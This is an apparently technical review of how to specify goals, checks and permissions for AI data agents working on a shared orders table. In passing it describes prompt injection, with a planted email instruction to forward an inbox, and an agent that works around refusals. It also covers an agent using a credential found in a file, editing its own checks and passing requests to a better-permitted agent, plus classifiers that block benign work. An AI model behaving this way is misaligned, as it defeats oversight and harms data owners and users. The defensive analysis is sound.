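The test of the document form used 99 questions about the retail database, which has 25 tables. Three models each answered the questions twice, once with only the database's structure and once with a four-kilobyte document as well. The document raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%. One type of error it corrected was adding up daily stock counts across all the days in the table, which gave totals about 1,000 times too large.

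Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and they deliberately included questions that depend on conventions like those their document explains. Their result still agrees with the finding that models can often do a calculation once someone specifies it. But even with the document, about a third of the answers were wrong.

A semantic layer also covers only the metrics that someone has defined. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested four models on questions that included undefined metrics, and even the strongest didn't always refuse or ask when it should have. Pillai also gave a model exact metric definitions without the rules about who may see which rows. The model's formulas were right, but its queries broke those rules on 35–47% of the questions. This is unsurprising, since the model had never seen the rules, but it shows that metric definitions don't specify who may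 see the data.

Likewise, a good shared definition of average order value would give every future user $56.25, but it would not stop an agent from deleting order rows that the billing team needs.

### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

Scientists can also fix their choices in advance by preregistering a study. Before they see the results, they publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Miao and colleagues list both among the established ways to constrain analysts' choices. A company can similarly store a dated copy of the written goal before it gives the agent access to the data.

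How much a plan settles depends on how detailed it is. Bertran and colleagues found disagreements even though the target quantity was fixed. When Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the target quantity fixed, the gap between beliefs was similar.

A more detailed plan did better in one trial. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented plan from the soccer study and let them depart from it when they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the plan left open did not change the conclusion. The trial used one plan and one dataset, so it shows only that a detailed plan can work. For agents to reach the same answer, a plan probably has to specify the exclusions, adjustments and statistical model as well as the quantity to estimate.

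Preregistration also relies on people not having seen the results, which is hard to guarantee with a company's own data because its analysts may have worked with the orders table for years. An agent also makes it easy to try many analyses and then register the most convenient one. Each analysis by Miao's agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Asking, assuming or giving several answers

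Even a carefully written goal leaves some choices open. When the agent reaches one, it can ask the user, make an assumption and record it, or return an answer for each interpretation.

Asking about everything wastes the user's time. Li and colleagues' agent got 64.9% of tasks right when told to ask two questions per task, and 88.9% when told to ask ten. But of the nine or ten questions it asked in the second case, on average nearly three were about matters that weren't critical, and nearly two had no answer in the task. It asked most of the important questions early.

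Li and colleagues wanted to stop their agent from abandoning questions it had already identified, so they moved the list of open questions out of the conversation and into the harness. The harness refused a final query until the agent had asked or explicitly dropped each question. On the 171 tasks, the agent then addressed 87.5% of the known ambiguities, up from 73.9% when it asked as it saw fit. Its accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.3%, but did not improve on a second set of 225 tasks. The blank items in a written goal could serve as such a list. Consulting the user may also reduce overstepping. Agents that did so in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often, though perhaps for other reasons.

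A question is worth asking if the answer could change the result. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants total revenue from a table with three completed orders, worth $100 together, and a pending order with no amount recorded. Including the pending order makes no difference yet, because the total is $100 either way. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it, and the agent needs to know which the user wants.

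Their method runs the competing queries on the data and on versions with plausible corrections. It asks the user about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different results. They tested it in 1,920 simulated conversations about sales data, each with one open choice of meaning and three about duplicate records. Picking one interpretation without asking gave 580 wrong answers. Asking about all four choices gave no wrong answers, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. The method also gave no wrong answers, and it asked less than one question per conversation on average. It guarantees correct answers only if the user answers truthfully and the intended interpretation is among those it considers. An agent that overlooks the second meaning of "remove" can't ensure that second condition.

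An agent can reasonably make an assumption where a convention exists or the user has left the choice to it. Gomm and colleagues argue that people often leave such choices open on purpose. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen is content to let the system choose sensible dates for summer, but a request for just "the average temperature" gives the system no basis for choosing a place. Gomm and colleagues recommend that systems disclose their choices and ask the user when they have no good basis for making one.

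Balaji and colleagues found that about 7–9% of decisions appeared in an analysis's code but not in its report, where the user would see them. A program or a second reader should therefore compare the list of assumptions with the code.

Assumptions also need recording when they make no difference at the time. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the databases in the AmbiQT benchmark contain redundant columns and tables, so one question can have several valid queries. Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries from AmbiQT and found that 1,206 pairs gave matching results on the original data. After they swapped two values in one column, 424 of those pairs gave different results. Because the swap was artificial, we can't tell from this how often real corrections would have the same effect. But other people do correct shared data, and without a record of the assumptions, nobody could tell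 why two reports that used to match no longer do.

Returning several answers saves the user a round of questions. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to give each interpretation together with its answer. For "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it would return one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for covering the valid interpretations of ambiguous requests and penalised it for inventing extra ones when a request was clear. The format allows up to five interpretations, but three independent choices with two options each make eight. The researchers think questions may work better when there are more than five.

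An agent can give several answers only when it is reading data. It can report both $56.25 and $50.00, but it can't both delete the repeated rows and keep them. If an unresolved choice would affect what it writes to shared data, the agent should ask and leave the data unchanged until someone replies.

### When the question changes along the way

The goal of an exploratory analysis seems hard to write down in advance. An analyst who looks through the orders for anything unusual doesn't yet know which quantity matters or which rows to leave out. A goal that fixed them at the start could lead the analyst to miss the discovery that would have made the work worthwhile.

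Lee and colleagues want an agent to adapt to such changes. In their air-quality session, an expert asks how July differed from other months, then selects the monitoring stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent adds a comparison of pollutants and proposes removing the wind-direction chart, and the expert approves. The expert's question has changed, but the limits on what the agent may do can stay the same.

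The written goal can change in the same way if each change produces a new version. Lee and colleagues propose recording the methods and assumptions behind each result, but they don't discuss versions of the specification itself. A new version could state what changed, why, and whether the analyst had already seen results that bear on the change. Each result would be labeled with the version it was produced under, so a colleague who finds two different averages could check whether they answer the same question. To save effort, the analyst could write a new version only when the quantity, population, inclusion rules, definitions or limits change, not for every new chart.

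Writing down the goal matters more when the agent can change data and the user makes follow-up requests. Huo and colleagues gave each task in BIRD-Interact a second stage because users' intentions develop as they work, and the second request can depend on tables or changes made in the first. When the goal is updated, it should therefore also mention anything that earlier steps have altered.

Versions show when the question changed, but they don't make the final answer more trustworthy. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposed beliefs reported almost the same results in the first of ten rounds. The gap grew as they explored, and again when they chose which result to report. An analyst could explore and choose in the same way, then write a seventh version that fits the most appealing finding. That finding is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on data not used in the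 exploration, such as next month's orders.

### A goal for the orders table

The request to "remove the duplicates and report the average order value" needs no exploration. The table below expands it into a full goal with the three parts Lee and colleagues propose.

| Part | Item | Text of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decision | We will offer free delivery on orders worth at least the average order value. |
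| | Quantity | The mean value per order, in dollars. |
| | Population and period | All orders in the shared orders table when the agent starts, whatever their date. |
| Inputs, results and use | Inclusion rules | Rows with the same order number record the same order. Count every order once, including orders that appear in more than one row. |
| | Metric definition | An order's value is the amount in one of its rows. Add up these values and divide by the number of orders. |
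| | Permitted inputs | The orders table only. |
| | Required outputs | The average, the number of orders, the number of surplus rows and a list of any assumptions. |
| Bounds and assurance | Limits | Skip surplus rows in the calculation only. Do not add, change or delete anything in the orders table or in anything built on it. |
| | Validation checks | The number of orders equals the number of different order numbers. The agent has changed no data. If rows with the same order number differ, stop and ask. |

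The sentence "Count every order once, including orders that appear in more than one row" makes $56.25 the correct answer. It rules out $50.00 and $62.00, and the metric definition rules out $64.58.

The rule "Do not add, change or delete anything in the orders table" protects the billing team. The user can write it without knowing about the refunds, because it protects everyone else who reads the table, whatever they use it for. A narrower rule, such as "keep any rows that the billing team needs", would require the user to know who those readers are. The list of outputs may also help the billing team, because someone who sees a report of 40 surplus rows, all for orders of $200, might ask whether the customers paid twice.

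If the user did want the surplus rows gone, the limit will keep the agent from deleting them, and the user will have to ask for a new version of the goal and find out who else must agree to it. That delay is worth accepting for a table that other people rely on, because it gives the billing team a chance to object while the rows still exist.

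## Turning the goal into checks, and testing the checks

A colleague who reads "Count every order once" in the written goal knows what to look for in the result, but a program needs a condition it can evaluate, such as "no order number occurs twice in the new table". *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title as the term for this translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check.

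Lahiri's example closely resembles the orders request. A user asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from a list, and tries it on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One possible program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both run without errors, so no automatic check can identify the right one until someone states what must be true of the output. The condition "every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input" accepts [1, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 2, 3, 4].

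### Four kinds of specification

Lahiri arranges specifications on a scale from partial to complete. The kind that takes the least effort is a test, which pairs an input with the output it should produce. A test takes minutes to write and needs no special software, but passing it guarantees nothing about other inputs. In data analysis, the input can be a small table. For the orders request, three rows are enough: one for a $50 order and two identical rows for a $200 order. The expected average is $125. An agent that keeps the duplicate row gets $150, one that removes both copies gets $50, and one that divides the total of all rows by the number of orders gets $225.

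Runtime assertions are conditions that a program checks each time it runs, so they cover real data as well as prepared examples. However, they slow the program down and reveal an error only when it occurs. Some assertions are postconditions, which must hold when an operation finishes. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark drawn from large Java projects.

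A logical contract is a condition that must hold for all possible inputs. Programmers write such contracts in languages like Dafny, which comes with an automated prover. A successful proof gives a stronger guarantee than any number of tests, but somebody has to express the condition in formal logic and often supply intermediate steps for the prover.

Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one narrow kind of task, are at the far end of the scale. A specification in such a language is complete enough for software to generate the program from it. The 3DGen system used this approach to produce provably correct programs for reading 20 standard network formats. The main drawback is the work of building the language and its compiler, and users can then express only what its designers provided for. A semantic layer that translates each metric into fixed SQL works similarly, though usually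 without a proof that the translation is correct.

Most analyses run on one dataset, and the user wants to know whether the result is right. Runtime assertions suit this, and a few tests on small tables can define beforehand what "right" means. A proof is more worthwhile for code that many analyses share, such as a company's standard routine for removing duplicates. But *MutDafny* (2025) points out that a program verified against a flawed specification may not behave as intended.

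### Measuring a specification against examples

Lahiri considers establishing that a specification is correct the central difficulty, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is a source of right answers. Software can compare a program with its specification, but it has nothing to compare the specification with, since the intent exists only in the user's head. Many users can't read formal logic, but they can usually say what the right output is for a small example, and testers can check a specification against such examples.

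Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defines two measures of this kind. Let φ(*x*, *y*) be a postcondition on an input *x* and an output *y*, and let *T* be a set of examples (*i*, *o*), each pairing an input with a correct output. The postcondition is sound on *T* if φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every example. To measure completeness, a program deliberately alters the outputs. If *T*<sub>1</sub> is the set of altered examples and *T*<sub>2</sub> contains those for which φ is false, then

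completeness = |*T*<sub>2</sub>| / |*T*<sub>1</sub>|.

A specification needs to score well on both soundness and completeness. A condition that is always true is sound on any examples but has a completeness of 0, and one that is always false has a completeness of 1 but rejects every correct result. Neither measure requires the finished program, so a user can test the specification before the agent starts work.

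Lahiri applied the measures to a specification that GPT-4 had written in Dafny for finding the common elements of two arrays, *a* and *b*. It placed two conditions on the result *r*:

- Every element of *r* is in both arrays: *x* ∈ *r* ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*).
- No element occurs twice in *r*.

Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5], which meets both conditions. But so do [4], [5] and the empty list, which has no elements that could break either condition. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. Lahiri's tool altered each correct output in up to five ways and gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6.

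The repair replaces "if" with "if and only if": *x* ∈ *r* ⇔ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*). Now 4 and 5 must both appear, so [4], [5] and the empty list all fail. The condition against repeats has to stay, or [4, 4, 5] would pass. The repaired specification still accepts [5, 4], correctly, because the task did not specify an order. Anyone who alters outputs to test a specification should check that the altered outputs are wrong.

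The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. It also found errors in the examples. One example gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a good specification fail. A failed soundness test can therefore mean that the example is wrong.

The alterations were simple random edits, such as dropping one element or inserting a random number. Dropping one element from [4, 5], for instance, never produces the empty list. Lahiri (2026) argues that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. *MutDafny* alters the program instead, using fault types that researchers had catalogued for six other programming languages. If an altered program behaves wrongly but still passes verification, the specification has a gap.

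### Five wrong results for the orders table

Suppose the user wants the cleaned orders as well as their average. The revised goal is to create a separate table with one row per order and leave the orders table unchanged. Before the agent starts, a program saves a snapshot of the orders table. The correct result is a new table of 960 rows with the original amounts, and an orders table that still has its 1,000 rows.

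The company tests its checks on five wrong results based on plausible mistakes:

- The new table is empty.
- The new table has 920 rows, because the agent dropped every order that appeared twice.
- The new table is an unchanged copy of all 1,000 rows.
- The new table has the right 960 orders, but one amount is different.
- The new table is correct, but the agent has deleted rows from the orders table.

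The company starts with two checks and then adds others one at a time.

| Checks in use | Newly rejected | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Order numbers in the new table are unique, and all of them exist in the snapshot | The unchanged 1,000 rows | 1/5 |
| Add: every order number in the snapshot is in the new table | The empty table and the 920 rows | 3/5 |
| Add: each order's amount matches the snapshot | The 960 rows with an altered amount | 4/5 |
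| Add: the orders table still matches the snapshot | The deletion from the orders table | 5/5 |

The starting pair has the same flaw as the common elements specification, so an empty table passes it just as an empty list passes the specification. Requiring every original order number is equivalent to changing "if" to "if and only if". No check on the new table alone could catch the deletion from the orders table, because the new table is correct.

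One of the starting checks, that all order numbers exist in the snapshot, rejects none of the five results because the list of mistakes includes no table with an invented order. The list also lacks a table in which the agent has "corrected" customer names. Such a table would pass every check, because the checks compare only order numbers and amounts. A score of 5/5 therefore means only that the checks catch these five mistakes, and the company should extend the list whenever an agent makes a new one.

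The checks also need testing on correct results. All of them accept the correct 960-row table. But if a colleague enters a new order while the agent is working, the orders table no longer matches the snapshot, and the last check rejects the agent's work even though the agent did nothing wrong. A better check for shared data is to search the database's log for changes made by the agent. A check that the new table has fewer rows than the old one would also reject a correct result if the old table had no duplicates.

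All these checks examine the data after the agent has finished. They include neither rules on sequences of actions nor data contracts, which check a table's declared structure where one step passes data to the next.

### Asking about inputs on which programs disagree

Someone has to supply the correct examples, and few users will write many of them. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that drafts the examples and asks the user only to judge them. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, picks a test that splits the programs as evenly as possible into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether that test is right. If the user says yes, it discards the programs that fail the test; if no, it discards those that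 pass. It can then pick another test.

If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*), which ranges from 0 when all programs agree to 1 when they split evenly. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the orders request: six keep one copy of each order, three drop repeated orders entirely, and one leaves every row in. On the three-row table, the test "the average is $125" passes six programs and fails four, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test on a table without duplicates scores 0 because every program returns the same average. After the user approves $125, only the six programs that keep one copy remain. The company can reuse the approved example to test later programs.

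Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, more than half of them PhD students. Each participant did three tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. In every task, they looked at candidate programs and said which one, if any, was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with the version in which users answer yes-or-no questions. With the other version, in which users type the expected output for each input they are shown, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. Both versions reduced the mental effort participants reported, and neither made them significantly slower.

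This is early evidence. Each percentage is based on about 15 judgements of short Python functions. The researchers also chose the tests in advance so that each would eliminate one or two of the five candidates. In ordinary use, a model may not produce such helpful tests.

Users can also give wrong answers, which eliminate the correct programs. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it.

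Later studies support asking users to choose. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) presents a system that asks multiple-choice questions about a whole class of inputs. For example, it might ask whether a table with several rows for the same user should produce one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions that asked for the output for a particular input. For table transformations the gap was smaller, 93.8% against 86.7%, but the multiple-choice answers took about 60 seconds instead of 99. A question for the orders request might be "If an order appears in two identical rows, should the new table contain two rows for it, one or none?"

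*PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies a similar method to database queries. A model writes up to 50 candidate queries, and the user answers questions until all the remaining queries are functionally equivalent.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested Aporia, a system that asks yes-or-no questions about a program's design, lists the answers and turns each into a set of tests. Fourteen programmers added features to a web application, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, and then described how their programs behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. But most paid little attention to the tests, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The improvement probably came more from the questions and the list of answers than from reading the tests.

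Comparing candidate programs can't reveal a choice that they all make in the same way. If all ten programs for the orders request drop the repeated orders, every test of that choice scores 0 and TiCoder has no basis for asking about it. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied what models fail to ask. Twelve models listed their questions before writing programs to analyse tables, and a separate model or a data query answered them in line with the benchmark's reference solution. The answers improved every model's accuracy, with the best rising from 72.4% to 81.7%. But in four models that the study examined closely, 38.6% to 72.2% of the remaining failures came from choices the model had never asked about.

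Hu and colleagues reduced the problem with a checklist that prompted models to consider which data to use, which records to include, how to calculate the result, what form it should take and how to treat edge cases. Accuracy was 9.7 to 18.0 percentage points higher with the checklist than when models listed whatever questions occurred to them. The checklist is based on errors that models had made in this kind of task, so it may help less on other tasks. Still, the gain is a reason to derive checks from each item of the written goal, even when the candidate programs agree.

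### When the work and the checks share an error

If the same model does the work and writes the checks, it can misread the request the same way in both. An agent that takes "remove the duplicates" to mean "discard every order that appears twice" will produce the 920-row table. It may then write a check that no order in the new table appeared twice in the original. The table will pass, which makes the user more confident in a wrong result.

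For one task in the collection of Dafny programs that Lahiri examined in 2024, GPT-4 wrote both the specification and the program but misunderstood the task. The program should have discarded every element that appeared more than once, but it kept one copy of each. The collection includes only programs that passed the prover, so this program had a valid proof and still did the wrong thing. Human reviewers caught the error.

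*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a faulty program influences the tests that a model writes after it. The researchers collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty program in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%. Models that saw both the description and the program did little better than models that saw only the program, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code. The percentages are low partly because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to detect.

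More tests and more reasoning didn't close the gap. When prompted to review its own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults. Keeping the faulty code out of view did help. For the orders, someone can start a separate conversation, give the model only the written goal, and have it write the checks before the agent writes any queries.

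This separation has little downside, but about three-quarters of the faults still went undetected. Similarly, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected test suites written by language models caught at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. The study concludes that people still have to confirm the expected outputs.

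A fresh conversation prevents a model from copying errors out of the work, but the model may still misread the goal in the same way twice. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested how often two readings of a text agree. One model turned the numerical entry requirements of clinical trials into a Dafny specification, another wrote a program for the same requirements, and the prover compared the two. When both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt, but that is little evidence that the list was right. When each model read the original text, even two copies of the same model agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. In one case that passed with a weaker model, the program had called the specification's own formula.

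Independent readings can therefore reveal passages the user needs to clarify. The disagreement rate may not apply to other work, because Maji told one model to read literally and the other to consider the intended meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both models could have made the same mistake and the study had no correct answers to check them against.

An example approved by the user adds information that doesn't come from the model. Suppose the user confirms that the three-row table should become two rows, one for each order, with an average of $125. A program that drops repeated orders entirely fails this example because it returns $50. The example also exposes a check with the same misunderstanding, because that check rejects the approved two-row table.

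The user still has to read each example carefully, so a few small ones are better than a long test suite. For the orders, a second example could have two rows with the same order number but different amounts, where the goal requires the agent to stop and ask. Each example should also show that the original table remains unchanged, or the user will have approved only the output. Once the user has approved the examples, the company should store them and the checks where the agent can't edit them, or the agent could make a wrong result pass by changing a check.

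## Limiting what the agent may read and change

An agent can't edit its own checks if it has no write access to the place where the company keeps them. Similarly, it can't delete rows from the orders table if it doesn't have permission to do so.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines the main terms. Authority is the range of resources a person or program may access and the effects they may produce. A permission covers one operation, such as reading the orders table. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive operation or to a wider grant.

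### Whose authority the agent carries

A database accepts or rejects a query based on the credentials sent with it, so the company has to choose whose credentials the agent will use.

The agent can act with the user's permissions, as OpenAI's in-house data agent does. But it then has permissions that the task doesn't need, such as permission to delete orders. The database's log may also record the agent's changes as the user's, in which case nobody can tell from it which of them deleted a row.

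Alternatively, the agent can have its own account. The log then separates its changes from the user's, and the company can give the account fewer permissions than an analyst has. But if many people share the agent, its account needs enough permissions for all of them. Suppose the finance team uses the agent to analyse salaries, and someone in another department asks it what a colleague earns. The database returns the salary because the agent's account may read the salary table. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe it as an intermediary using authority that the original requester may not have. The problem can also occur between agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission can pass its request to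 one that has it, and the second agent is likely to comply because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

A grant for one task can avoid both problems if the database checks the user's permissions as well as the agent's. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how an access token can support this. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and an authorisation server issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the service receiving it can tell who is acting and for whom. However, naming both parties doesn't reduce what they may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that established standards can record a whole chain of delegation without narrowing the authority at each step.

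Someone therefore has to choose the narrower scope. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of delegation. Full delegation lets the agent do everything the user can. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances. Permission to read the orders table until six o'clock is both scoped and conditional.

Limiting an agent's permissions does little good if the agent can find a broader credential, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file. Some companies keep credentials in a vault, which gives the agent only a reference to them. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design in which the user approves a description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out the matching operation. Neither design would have helped PocketOS unless the company had also removed the exposed credential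 from the file.

### When the user, the data owner and the organisation disagree

Suppose the user does want the surplus rows deleted, but the finance department owns the orders table and forbids deletions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking for such conflicts. Organisational intent (company policy) comes first, followed by role intent (the job the agent does in the organisation) and then developer intent (how the developer configured the agent). A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open but can't authorise what a higher one prohibits.

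Copty and colleagues test the user's request against the other three instead of ranking it with them, because it may be legitimate, mistaken, outside the agent's job or malicious. A user can't widen the agent's role just by asking.

The owner of a table has no separate place either, though Zhou and Zhang count resource owners among those who can impose limits. Most conflicts can be settled by a simpler rule that the agent may do only what every party allows. The finance department's ban then rules out deletion, and a user who disagrees has to persuade the department, not the agent. A ranking is needed when one party requires what another forbids. If company policy tells staff to delete a customer's records on request and the table's owner forbids all deletions, no action satisfies both. Under the ranking of Copty and colleagues, company policy would take precedence.

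To apply the ranking, they have a model condense the three sources into an "Intent Profile" of the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data and boundaries. A second model uses the profile to classify each request as benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) or malicious. They tested this on 887 artificial requests to 35 agents and scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the requests in a class and is usually right when it assigns a request to that class. The classifier averaged 45% across the four classes when it used the original policies and configuration, and 79% when it used the profile. Its score on out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%.

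This test used short, invented policy summaries, whereas a real company's rules are scattered across many documents. The verdicts are also a model's estimates, and wrong ones can block legitimate work. In a simulated test where a model used the profile to rewrite or block requests, agents refused more out-of-scope requests (85%, up from 49%) but completed fewer benign ones (91%, down from 97%).

Copty and colleagues stress that an agent can violate intent with a tool call it has permission to make. The profile catches such a call only if its sources cover the case. For example, if the finance department bans deleting duplicates but nobody has written the ban down, deleting them looks like part of a data-cleaning agent's job.

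### Least privilege on a shared table

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. Those permissions are harder to determine for an agent because it chooses its own method. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can produce a report either by processing records locally or by sending them to a hosted service. The second method discloses the records to the service. Permission to read data doesn't include permission to send it elsewhere, so the company should choose a method before granting permissions.

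Databases have separate permissions for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. An analysis usually only needs to read its source tables. PocketOS's token lacked this kind of separation.

A permission can also cover part of a table. A column limit could hide customer names from an agent that only adds up amounts. For the orders, though, the written goal requires the agent to stop and ask if rows with the same order number differ, and the agent can't compare columns it can't see.

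Limits on which rows an agent can access need even more care. When such a limit applies to reading, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, leaves out the hidden rows without raising an error. If a user asked for the average order value across all regions, an agent that could see only one region's orders would return that region's average, and neither the agent nor the user might notice the omission. Whoever sets a row limit should tell the user, who can then correct the written goal to state which rows it covers.

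An agent's permissions should end when its task does. Database permissions normally last until someone withdraws them, so a temporary credential is safer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that checking permissions at the start of a long task isn't enough, because withdrawing a permission must also interrupt agents that are already working. It also warns of agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. Withdrawing permission can't recall data that the agent has already copied.

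### Progent: rules for every tool call

Database permissions don't cover an agent's other tools, such as email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to all of them. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and compares each call with a policy, which is a list of rules of the form

*E t* when {*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>}, fallback *f*.

*E* is "allow" or "forbid", *t* is the name of a tool, each *e* is a condition on the tool's arguments, and *f* is what happens if the rule blocks a call. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. If the agent has suitable tools, two rules are enough for the orders task:

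- allow `read_table` when {table = "orders"}
- allow `create_table` when {name = "orders_clean"}

Progent checks the rules for the tool in question, starting with those that forbid. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. An attempt to delete rows fails here because no rule mentions a deletion tool. No model takes part in this decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same verdict. (Rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions need more than this.)

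Such rules work best when a call's arguments show what it will do, but many data agents have one tool that runs any SQL statement. A rule might allow only statements that begin with SELECT, the keyword for reading, but a SELECT statement can call a stored function that deletes rows. Database permissions usually stop this, because the database checks the deletion itself. An exception is a function set up to run with its owner's permissions.

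#### When Progent blocks a call

When a call is blocked, the system can end the run, ask the user to decide or return an error message to the agent. By default, Progent returns a message with the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This lets the agent keep working but may also lead it to find another route to the same result. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and seemed to work around the refusals. When the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

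#### Policies written and updated by a model

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts the policy from the request and the list of tools. It does this before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted.

An agent may discover only partway through a task that it needs more permissions. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes permissions to read emails and send Slack messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the messages to that name. One of the emails then turns out to contain a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

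Ordinary code decides whether each proposed policy is wider than the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing that *P* doesn't. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to look for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. If one exists, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Restricting the Slack messages passes this test. Permission to send email does not, even if the planted instruction has fooled the model into proposing it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, since the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

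An organisation, a developer and a user, in that order of priority, can each add fixed policies that apply to every task. If a higher policy forbids a call, no lower one can allow it. This ranks prohibitions in a similar way to Copty and colleagues, but without relying on a model's judgement. However, a call that a higher policy expressly allows is never checked against the task's own rules. An organisation that allowed all reading would therefore cancel any limit on reading in the task's policy, so it should use its fixed policies mainly to forbid calls.

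#### Results and costs

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. Both tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, resisted most attacks without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the share that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%.

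The researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the main results don't measure the guarantee. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which by itself cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness.

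Progent requires some of the user's attention, although only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. It also adds computing time, for which Shi and colleagues give no figures. *TraceGrant* (2026) reports figures for a system that attaches a security contract to each task. With that system, AgentDojo tasks took 1.32 times as long and the model processed 1.37 times as much text. TraceGrant adds about one model call per task. Progent calls a model to write the first policy and again after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs an update, so its overhead may well be larger.

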